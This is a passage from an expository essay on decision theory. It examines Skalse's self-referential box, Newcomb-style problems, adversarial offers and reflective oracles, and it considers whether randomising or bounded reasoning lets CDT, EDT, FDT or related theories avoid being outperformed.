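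### Choosing rightly and ending up poorer

The remaining reply accepts that everyone at the box faces the same problem, but denies that XDT gives bad advice. XDT's followers get $1,000 if it recommends the transparent box and nothing if it recommends the opaque one, so recommending the transparent box is the best that XDT can do for them. (This doesn't help a theory that recommends the opaque box.)

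The difficulty, according to Skalse, is that we presumably don't want to say that YDT's followers are wrong to take the full box. Two people facing the same boxes with the same information and desires could then be right to take different amounts, one $1,000 and the other $2,000, because they follow different decision theories.

This is strange, because people consult a decision theory to find out which choice is right, and here they would have to know which theory they follow before they could know what they ought to do. It also seems to give XDT's followers a reason to abandon it. Suppose one of them gives up XDT while standing in front of the box. The box is still full, and taking it is now the right choice for her. If her defence of XDT is correct, she could have been $1,000 richer, and just as rational, by changing her mind a minute earlier.

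The reply conflates two comparisons. The first is between the $1,000 and the $0 that XDT's followers would get from two different recommendations. The second is between the $1,000 and the $2,000 that one person would get from two different choices, once XDT's recommendation has determined what is in the box. A defender of XDT has to explain why the first comparison should guide someone making the second. Skalse doesn't try to work this out, but suspects it would amount to saying the two followers face different problems after all.

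### Losing money when one could walk away

Another response is to stop asking whether a theory's followers are ever outperformed. Oesterheld and Conitzer object only to theories that lead people to lose money voluntarily. In Adversarial Offer, CDT values one of the two boxes, each priced at $1, at $1.50 or more, although the buyer loses $0.25 on average whichever box he takes.

A practical reason to care more about such losses is that a seller who can predict causal decision theorists has an incentive to look for them, whereas nobody profits from offering Skalse's box, because people don't pay to take part. The seller also doesn't need to be right 75% of the time. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in each box she expects the buyer not to take. CDT still values one of the boxes at $1.05 or more, but the box he buys is worth only 0.45 × $2.10 = $0.945 on average.

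Oesterheld and Conitzer also turn the average loss into a certain one. On Monday, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer knows he will follow CDT on Tuesday and expects to lose $0.25, so CDT recommends paying. He loses $0.20, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

A self-referential box can't force a loss on the followers of every theory, because any theory can recommend not buying it. Suppose somebody sells a box for $1 and has put $3 in it unless XDT permits buying it. If XDT recommends walking away, its followers miss a profit of $2 but lose nothing.

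A possible repair to CDT shows how different the two standards are. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that the buyer in Adversarial Offer might use several sets of credences, including one on which the first box is probably empty and another on which the second box is, and judge each option by the set that makes it look worst. He would then buy neither box, but would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Faced with a box built around this repaired theory, he would consider the possibility that the opaque box is empty and take the $1,000. The box would therefore be full, so others can still do better than him, even though the repair stops him from losing money.

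EDT has difficulties of its own when opportunities are equal. Wells adds a predictor and a light to the example with the cheque and the invoice. After the coin determines what is in the box, the predictor forecasts whether the agent will pay $3,000 for the box. The light is on if the box contains the cheque and the predictor expects her not to pay, and off if the box contains the invoice and the predictor expects her to pay. In the other two cases, a second coin determines whether the light is on. She may look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 not to see it.

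Assume that the predictor is always right. The values that EDT gives to her options after looking are then:

| | Paying for the box | Taking it for nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $3,000 | About $2,667 |
| Light off | About −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

If a follower of EDT looked at the light, she would pay for the box whatever she saw, and would lose $2,000 on average. She can foresee this, so she pays the $2,000 fee, takes the box for free without looking, and loses $1,000 on average. A follower of CDT looks at the light, takes the box for free, and gains $1,000. The first coin gave them both the same chance of getting the cheque.

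### Newcomb's Revenge

Defenders of FDT have tried to describe a class of problems that includes Newcomb's but excludes traps. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, doubts there is a principled way to do it. In a problem he calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon tries to detect what the agent would do in the ordinary Newcomb problem. She puts the million in the opaque box if the agent would two-box there, and otherwise leaves it empty. Everyone should take both boxes in the new problem. People disposed to one-box in the ordinary problem then get $1,000, and people disposed to two-box get $1,001,000.

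FDT's defenders may call it unfair for a demon to give a million to people with a two-boxing disposition, but Schwarz thinks this is no more unfair than the original problem, in which the demon gives a million to people with a one-boxing disposition. *functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* uses a similar example to argue that Newcomb's problem is unfair in exactly the same way. One reader of Schwarz's post replied that people often reward each other for being trustworthy, whereas demons who take revenge on the trustworthy are rare.

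*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* replies that a predictor may simulate the agent but may not deceive her about which problem she is in, even inside the simulation. If the simulated follower of FDT knows she is in Newcomb's Revenge, she two-boxes, because that fills the real agent's box, and the real agent gets $1,001,000. FDT does badly only if the demon makes the simulated agent believe she is in the ordinary problem. But if that is allowed, so is "Newcomb's Apology", where the million goes to people who would one-box in the ordinary problem, and FDT does better. The essay suggests that such cases cancel out, leaving only the problems without deception.

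A commenter asked how the simulated agent could know that her answer would count towards Newcomb's Revenge. If she knew, her answer would no longer show what she would do in the ordinary problem, which is what the demon wanted to find out. The essay's author replied with the example of an agent who might be in a small Newcomb problem, with boxes worth $1 and $1,000, or in a simulation whose answer determines whether someone gets $1 billion for two-boxing. FDT would then recommend two-boxing even in the small problem. So FDT has no answer to a Newcomb problem until we specify which other problems the agent might be in. The rule about deception also doesn't cover a demon who detects the agent's disposition without simulating her, perhaps by scanning her brain.

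None of this excludes Skalse's box. Whoever fills it can give XDT the same description that the decision maker gets, so there is no deception, and they don't need to know anything about the decision maker's theory. The argument that traps cancel out is stronger, at least with Skalse's figures. If a box built around FDT and a box built around CDT are given equal weight, informed followers of the two theories get equal totals, because each gets $1,000 less than the other at their own theory's box.

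With other figures, the losses may not cancel. Suppose a full box holds $3,000, FDT recommends the transparent box in its own problem, and CDT, given the credences named in the rule, recommends the opaque box in its own. An FDT follower then gets $2,000 less at FDT's box, while a CDT follower gets only $1,000 less at CDT's. The losses also don't cancel between XDT and the rival described earlier that copies it everywhere except in XDT's own box. To make all such boxes cancel out, one would have to choose the weights for that purpose.

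### A rock that does better

*LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* uses a game instead of a box to argue that no agent is best in every problem. LDT, or logical decision theory, is a general name for theories like FDT. In the game, two players each ask for a whole number of dollars. If the requests add up to $10 or less, both get what they asked for, and otherwise neither gets anything. Suppose a follower of LDT plays against a rock with "$9" painted on it. The follower's best request is $1, so the rock gets $9. When two followers of LDT play each other, by symmetry each gets at most $5 on average. The rock therefore does better against a follower of LDT than another follower of LDT would.

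The post extends the argument to any agent X. If X always gives in to the rock, X does worse than the rock when the opponent is a copy of X. If X sometimes refuses, X gets less than $1 on average against the rock, while an agent who always asks for $1 gets $1.

A commenter objected that the game against a follower of LDT isn't a fair problem. The follower gives in to a natural rock but not to someone who decides to behave like one, so the payoff depends on how her opponent came to ask for $9. The post's author answered that if playing against LDT is unfair, perhaps LDT shouldn't count as a fair agent. The two problems still differ, because Skalse's box pays the same to anyone who takes it, however they came to do so. The commenter's objection is also no defense of a theory that refuses to give in to the rock, since a rock doesn't respond to anyone.

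*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* similarly distinguishes predictors who respond to an agent's decision from predictors who respond to which algorithm she runs. If a predictor merely recognises followers of FDT and assumes that they will one-box, those followers should take both boxes. The essay's own version of FDT follows CDT's recommendation unless the agent finds a process in the world that matches her own reasoning and expects to do better by treating the two as making the same choice.

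This version can do worse than ordinary FDT when the box's contents depend on what this version recommends. Suppose the agent is 70% confident that the box is full, so CDT values taking it at $1,400. If she treats the calculation that determined the box's contents as matching her own, she can expect at most $1,000. She therefore keeps to CDT's recommendation, takes the opaque box, and finds it empty.

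### A theorem about theories that work only through acts

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, proves that under two assumptions one theory does at least as well as every other, which seems to conflict with Skalse's argument. Sjölander models a population of agents with a set of equations, one of which determines the theory each agent follows, and measures a theory's success by the average utility the agents would get if a policy-maker made them all follow it.

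The winning theory is personal decision theory (PDT), which recommends that each agent choose whatever would benefit *that agent* most. Sjölander's version of CDT uses averages for the whole population. If smoking would be good for 60% of people and bad for the rest, that version recommends smoking to everyone, whereas PDT recommends it only to the people it would be good for.

One assumption is that the followers of a theory have correct models of whatever the theory requires them to consider. For PDT, this means agents know exactly what each option would bring them. The other assumption is that a theory affects people's utility only through their acts, so changing someone's theory while keeping the act the same makes no difference to their utility. Given both assumptions, the result is not surprising, because someone who knows what every option would yield and takes the best one can't do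 worse than other people would with the same options.

Newcomb's problem violates the second assumption if the predictor responds to people's theories, because switching from EDT to CDT then changes the forecast as well as the act. Sjölander calculates that CDT still does better than EDT if the switch raises the probability of a two-boxing forecast by less than the ratio of the small sum to the large one. With $1,000 and $1,000,000, the threshold is a tenth of a percentage point.

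Skalse's box built around PDT doesn't violate the second assumption, because its contents depend on what PDT permits, not on which theory the chooser follows. Anyone who takes the opaque box therefore gets the same amount.

The assumption about correct models fails. As with CDT's box, if a follower of PDT knew what was inside, PDT's recommendation would depend on that knowledge, and the box would have to contain the opposite. No follower of PDT can have a correct model of this box, so the theorem doesn't apply to it and there is no conflict with Skalse.

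Sjölander noticed a "touch of circularity" in assuming correct models for EDT. EDT evaluates an option by how well the people who choose it actually do, which depends on what people choose. Sjölander's answer is that the agents' model comes first and causes their choices, and the facts may then turn out to match it. CDT and PDT are supposed to avoid the circularity because what an option would bring is settled before anyone chooses. But what the opaque box would bring depends on what PDT permits someone with a given model to do, so the circularity returns, and this time the facts can't match the model.

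The second assumption can also fail if whoever fills the box consults the chooser's own model. Sjölander allows people's theories to influence their models, so changing the chooser's theory could change the contents of the box. If the rule specifies a fixed model instead, as in Skalse's version with a named prior, only the first assumption fails, and only for the theory in the rule. A follower of PDT can have a correct model of a box built around CDT, and she then gets as much from it as anyone can.

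## Bounded reasoning and randomisation as ways out, 2015–2026

CDT's box becomes inconsistent only for an agent who can work out what CDT permits. One way out is therefore to study agents who can't deduce everything. Another is to let the agent toss a coin, so that even someone who fully understands her decision theory can't predict which box she will take.

Oesterheld and colleagues took the first approach. They started from the Simplified Adversarial Offer, their name for the earlier choice between a sure 1/2 and an option that pays 1 if the agent's own program picks the sure 1/2 and 0 otherwise.

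They prove that no agent can face this offer if it chooses deterministically, is logically omniscient and always takes the option it knows to be worth more. Such an agent knows which option its program picks, and therefore what both options pay. The other option always pays more, so the agent would have to take it, but an agent can't do something its program doesn't do.

As noted earlier, multiplying these payoffs by $2,000 gives those of an XDT follower at Skalse's box:

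| The program, or XDT, picks | Sure option | Other option | Transparent box | Opaque box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sure option, or the transparent box | 1/2 | 1 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| The other option, or the opaque box | 1/2 | 0 | $1,000 | $0 |

The match fails if XDT permits taking either box. The opaque box is then empty even for a follower who takes the transparent one, whereas in the offer a deterministic program always picks one option and the payoff depends on that pick. The offer's payoffs also depend on the program of whoever is choosing, so nobody else can collect the 1.

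Oesterheld and colleagues have a second reason for giving up omniscience, unrelated to self-reference. Suppose an agent must choose between a sure 0.6 and a bet that pays 1 if the 10^100th binary digit of π is a 1. Standard decision theory recommends only that the agent calculate the digit and then take the better option. Probably nobody can do that calculation, and it seems sensible to take the 0.6.

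### Learning which promises to believe

Their theory covers an agent that faces an endless series of decisions. In each round, the agent picks an option and estimates the reward it will get. A *hypothesis* is a rule that recommends an option in each round and promises a reward for taking it. The theory places two conditions on the agent.

The agent must not overestimate, which means that in the long run its average estimate must not exceed its average reward. To justify ignoring any hypothesis that keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must repeatedly test that hypothesis by doing what it recommends. Across those tests, the total reward minus the total promised reward must fall without limit.

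Not overestimating is a weak requirement by itself. In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, an agent that always took the second option and expected 0 would satisfy it. But one hypothesis recommends the sure option in every round and promises 1/2. Its promise is exactly right in every test, so its record stays at 0 and the agent never has grounds for ignoring it. The agent's own estimate must therefore be at least 1/2 in all but finitely many rounds. Because the agent may not overestimate, its average reward must also approach 1/2. The second option pays 0 whenever the agent takes it, so the agent has to take the sure option in nearly every round, and it comes to expect 1/2.

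Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by running an auction in each round. Every hypothesis has a budget, and its bid is its promise or its whole budget, whichever is smaller. The agent follows the highest bidder, then subtracts the bid from that hypothesis's budget and adds the reward. Each budget also receives a small allowance that shrinks over time but whose total grows without limit.

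The paper suggests an allowance of 1/(*n* × *i*²) for hypothesis number *i* in round *n*. Suppose there are only two hypotheses. Number 1 recommends the sure option and promises 1/2, and number 2 recommends the other option and promises 1. Both budgets are empty in the opening round. After that, number 2 can't win until its budget exceeds 1/2, which happens in round 5. The agent then takes the other option and gets 0, and number 2 loses its entire budget. It wins again in rounds 34 and 249, and then not until about round 1,840. By round 249, the agent has earned about 0.49 per round.

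These agents need slightly more computing time than any of the hypotheses they consider. If the agent's choices were as easy to compute as the hypotheses, one hypothesis could always recommend an option the agent won't choose and promise a payoff of 1 for it. This would bring back the diagonal construction, because the agent could test the hypothesis only by choosing the option it recommends, which the agent never does.

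### What this leaves open for a single choice

The theory replaces a contradiction with definite advice that an actual program can follow. At least in the long run, it also protects agents from the money-losing schemes that Oesterheld and Conitzer used against CDT. If the agent can easily identify an option that guarantees some amount, such as walking away without a loss, it learns to earn at least that amount on average.

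However, Skalse's decision maker chooses only once, whereas both conditions concern what happens in the limit. An agent could take the second option in the first million rounds, then switch permanently to the sure one, and still meet both conditions. Oesterheld and colleagues accept this, saying that a rational agent must learn to bet correctly on the digits of π but need not do so from the start.

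I don't think limited computing power is the main explanation here, either. The theory assigns a reward only to the option the agent takes. The agent never takes the second option in a round when its program picks the first, so it never receives the payoff of 1 and is in effect choosing between 1/2 and 0. A causal decision theorist would reply that the agent could have received the 1 in nearly every round. The theory agrees with EDT on this point, as Oesterheld and colleagues say it generally does, and its agents learn to one-box in Newcomb's problem.

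Others can also do better than an agent that follows the theory. Suppose someone offers such an agent a daily choice between $1,000 and an opaque box whose contents depend on the agent's program. The agent learns to take the $1,000, so the opaque box is nearly always full, and a bystander who knows this can take the box and get $2,000 nearly every day.

Researchers who study learning often measure this kind of shortfall as *regret*, which is how much more the agent would have earned by sticking to the best single option. In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, a deterministic agent that takes the sure option in a fraction *f* of rounds earns *f*/2 per round. Always taking the second option would have paid *f*, and always taking the sure one would have paid 1/2. The regret is therefore at least 1/4, and equals 1/4 only when *f* is 1/2. At that point the agent earns 1/4 per round, half of what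 it could get by always taking the sure option. The agent has to randomise to eliminate the regret without losing money.

### A program that contradicts its oracle

In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions an ordinary program may be unable to answer. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes one that answers questions about programs that use the same oracle. A program can ask whether the probability that some program outputs 1 is greater than a given number. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above that number and no if it is below. If the two are equal, it may answer at random.

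A program can query an oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with a probability above 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle were certain to answer yes, the program would always output 0, so the answer should have been no. If the oracle were certain to answer no, the program would always output 1, so the answer should have been yes. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 1/2, which is the only case where the oracle may answer at random.

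No other mixture works. If the oracle answered yes with probability 0.4, for example, the program would output 1 with probability 0.6, which is above 1/2, so the oracle should always have answered yes. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues restate the example in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) and note that every oracle of this kind must answer yes to this program's question with probability 1/2. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) uses the same definition, which lets the oracle randomise only when the program's probability of outputting 1 exactly equals the number in the question.

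Fallenstein and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to prove that such an oracle exists. Wyeth and colleagues show that an ordinary program can approximate at least one such oracle better and better, although the program can never determine how close it has come.

The 2015 paper uses the oracle to define an agent that follows CDT. The agent asks the oracle one question to learn which of two options has the higher expected value, and if they are tied, it may choose at random. The paper doesn't discuss offers like the one above, but its construction applies to them if a separate run of the agent's program determines what the second option pays. Let *p* be the probability that the program takes the second option, which is then worth 1 − *p* on average. If *p* were below 1/2, the second option would be worth more than the sure payoff, so the agent would always take it and *p* would be 1. If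 *p* were above 1/2, the agent would always take the sure option and *p* would be 0. The only consistent value is therefore *p* = 1/2.

This agent has accurate beliefs about its own program and still follows CDT. An agent that may randomise can therefore satisfy the other two assumptions in the impossibility proof. Fallenstein and colleagues compare the result to Matching Pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. If each player can predict the other, a player who settles on heads will wish she had settled on tails, but one who tosses her coin will have no such regret. Randomising at the opaque box similarly passes ratificationism's test, which neither box passes by itself.

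An agent may still have trouble finding this solution by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that learn from rewards in problems where the reward can depend on the agent's policy. It proves that a policy that passes the test always exists in this setting, but that in some cases a learning agent normally can't settle on any policy.

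The reflective oracle also doesn't favour CDT in particular. It can give an agent consistent beliefs about itself, but the agent still needs a rule for acting on them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser et al., 2025) uses reflective oracles for agents that predict their own actions along with everything else and treat their choices as evidence, as EDT does. Two copies of such an agent cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma.

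### A smoothed version of the box

Skalse's rule can be changed to leave room for randomising. Let XDT specify a probability *p* of taking the opaque box, and let that box hold $2,000 with probability 1 − *p*. To set this up, someone only has to run XDT once, let the program toss its own coins, and put the money in if that run takes the transparent box. A follower of XDT then tosses fresh coins of her own. On average she gets

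(1 − *p*) × $1,000 + *p* × (1 − *p*) × $2,000 = $1,000 × (1 + *p* − 2*p*²)

A rival who knows *p* gets either $1,000 from the transparent box or an average of $2,000 × (1 − *p*) from the opaque one, whichever is more.

| XDT's probability *p* | Chance that the opaque box is full | A follower's average | The best a rival can average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| 1/4 | 75% | $1,125 | $1,500 |
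| 1/2 | 50% | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 3/4 | 25% | $625 | $1,000 |
| 1 | 0% | $0 | $1,000 |

At *p* = 1/2, no rival does better on average, so this box is not a counterexample to a theory that tells its followers to toss a fair coin. But followers earn the most at *p* = 1/4, where a rival can make $375 more. XDT can close that gap by moving from 1/4 to 1/2, but only because everyone then earns less, its followers by $125 and the rival by $500.

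This makes it less attractive to demand that nobody ever outperform a theory's followers. Oesterheld and colleagues make the same complaint about minimising regret, using a version of Newcomb's problem. For an agent that one-boxes with probability *p*, one-boxing is worth 1/4 + *p*/2 and two-boxing is worth *p*/4 more. Always one-boxing therefore earns 3/4 with a regret of 1/4, while always two-boxing earns only 1/4 with no regret.

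CDT and FDT give different recommendations for the smoothed box. A follower of CDT who knew that *p* was 1/4 would value the opaque box at $1,500 and take it with certainty, so 1/4 is not a fixed point for CDT, though 1/2 is. EDT gives the same recommendation as CDT once the agent knows *p*, because the two runs use separate coins and she learns nothing more about the box from her own act. If FDT treats the probability itself as the output of the agent's procedure, it recommends 1/4, based on the averages in the third column. Its followers then have to accept that anyone else could take the opaque box and expect $1,500.

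Even CDT doesn't quite recommend 1/2. When the opaque box is full half the time, each box is worth $1,000 on average, so CDT permits taking either one or randomising between them with any probabilities. If CDT's followers always took the opaque box, a run of their program would do so too, and the box would be empty. The solution therefore needs something beyond CDT to hold the probability at exactly 1/2. A reflective oracle does this by definition, but an ordinary follower of CDT has no reason to prefer a fair coin to a biased one.

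### Boxes whose contents change suddenly

The smoothed box has a solution because its contents change gradually with *p*, rather than suddenly as under the original rule. If any chance of taking the box counts as permission, the box is full when *p* is 0 and empty when *p* is one in a million. A follower who randomises then does worse on average than someone who takes the transparent box. CDT again has no fixed point, because the opaque box is the better choice at *p* = 0 and the worse one at every other value.

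Suppose instead that XDT counts as permitting the opaque box only if it allows someone to take it for certain. The box is then full for every *p* below 1, and a follower gets $1,000 + *p* × $1,000 on average. At *p* = 0.999 this is $1,999, a dollar less than a rival gets. Moving *p* closer to 1 shrinks the difference but can't remove it, and at *p* = 1 the box is empty, so no value of *p* is best.

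Someone who had to rely on a reflective oracle couldn't carry out the original rule, because they would have to ask whether *p* is greater than 0, and the oracle may answer at random when *p* is exactly 0. If the oracle answers yes at least half the time, the opaque box is full at most half the time. A follower of CDT can then consistently take the transparent box for certain, and nobody else can do better on average. Under Skalse's original rule, though, the opaque box would always be full in this case. Someone who can tell by reading XDT's program that it never takes the opaque box doesn't need the oracle and can follow the rule exactly.

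The ten-box problem of 2012 has a similar jump. If a follower takes each box with probability 0.1, the tie-breaking rule puts the money in box 1, but if she takes box 1 slightly more often than the others, the money moves to box 2. The theorem in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* uses this kind of jump to defeat every mixture. An observer assigns a credence to the agent's taking each of *n* boxes, and the predictor, described earlier, rewards taking the lowest-numbered box whose credence is at most 1/*n*. There is always such a box, since *n* credences above 1/*n* would add up to more than 1. If the credences match the agent's probabilities, the agent misses the reward with probability at least 1 − 1/*n*, however it randomises.

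A gradual rule would remove the advantage of knowing the agent's probabilities. With ten boxes, the predictor could put the reward in box *i* with probability (1 − *p*ᵢ)/9, where *p*ᵢ is the agent's probability of taking that box. If she chose evenly among the boxes, each would be equally likely to hold the reward, and nobody could improve on her 10% chance. If she always took box 1, she would never win, but even then a rival could win only one time in nine.

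*Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* states that its theorem doesn't apply to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal learning agent. In AIXI's setting, an option's payoff can't depend on how likely the agent thinks it is to choose that option. This restriction works much like the fairness conditions proposed to exclude boxes like Skalse's. It has a similar drawback, since real agents are part of the world, and others can study them and set payoffs based on what they learn.

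### A general limit on predictors?

These boxes can be filled only if someone can predict what a theory recommends. *Fixed Points, a Predictor-Impossibility Theorem, and Applications* (Altman, 2026) announces a result whose name suggests that such prediction may be impossible. The result concerns a numbered series of programs, each of which accepts or rejects every string in its own finite set. If a program accepts at least one string, its "stage language" consists of the strings it rejects. Otherwise, its stage language is empty. The theorem states that no computable procedure can produce, for every number in the series, a program that accepts exactly the corresponding stage language.

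The proof assumes such a procedure exists, then uses the recursion theorem to find a program that behaves like its own predictor, except that it always accepts one particular string. Among all other strings, the program would have to accept exactly the ones it rejects.

The theorem concerns one procedure that works for the whole series, whereas the person filling an opaque box needs to run only one theory on one announcement. The theorem also isn't about choice, since it involves no agents, payoffs or credences.

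The theorem also conflicts with its own assumptions. Altman assumes that every program in the series finishes on every string in its finite set. A predictor could then run the program on all of those strings, note which ones it rejects, and get the stage language right every time. But the recursion theorem applies to a numbering of all programs, including those that never finish. The paper then derives that P differs from NP, which would mean that some problems have solutions a computer can check quickly but not find quickly. This argument doesn't settle whether P differs from NP, which is still an open question.

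### Whether an agent may toss a coin

Randomising helps only if the source of randomness is independent of whatever fills the box. Oesterheld and colleagues think that artificial agents could nearly always arrange this, because an adversary would need to know the machine's program, its exact state and all its inputs. But they don't require independent randomness, because a theory of choice should assume as little as possible about the problems an agent faces, and an agent might have no independent source. Randomising would not make the Simplified Adversarial Offer any easier for such an agent.

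Neal points out that people can also randomise in their heads, for example by taking one box if the digits of their phone number add up to an even number. This is effectively random to someone who hasn't yet done the sum, but a predictor who simulated that person's thoughts in enough detail could do the sum too.

Newcomb's problem can favour people who randomise if the opaque box's contents change abruptly with the probability of one-boxing. In Neal's example, half the participants one-box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. The predictor can tell the two groups apart perfectly and forecasts each person's likelier choice, so it is right 80% of the time. Someone in the first group always has the million waiting for her but takes both boxes one time in five. She averages $1,000,200, more than she would get by always one-boxing.

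Neal finds Nozick's rule against randomising unmotivated, and compares it to leaving the box empty for anyone whose deliberation involves logarithms. But randomising does disturb the problem, because once the participant has settled on one-boxing with probability 0.8, she can infer that the million is there. She can then be certain that the forecast is right if she one-boxes and wrong if she two-boxes, whereas a proper Newcomb problem requires her to be equally confident in it either way. Neal considers weakening this requirement so that she only has to be 80% confident in the forecast overall.

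Neal also mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's suggestion to smooth Newcomb's problem in the same way as the box above. If the predictor expects someone to one-box with probability *p*, it fills the opaque box with probability *p*. The same participant would average only $800,200. EDT recommends *p* = 1, which brings $1,000,000, and CDT recommends *p* = 0, because two-boxing is $1,000 better whatever the box contains. So smoothing gives CDT a stable answer in Skalse's problem but doesn't resolve its old disagreement with EDT about Newcomb's problem.

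Neal sees no reason for most participants to randomise in the standard problem, since the usual arguments favour either one box or two. He finds an exception when each simulation of a participant's thoughts is somewhat unreliable, so the predictor runs several. A participant who thinks she may be in one of those simulations can then do best by choosing at random.
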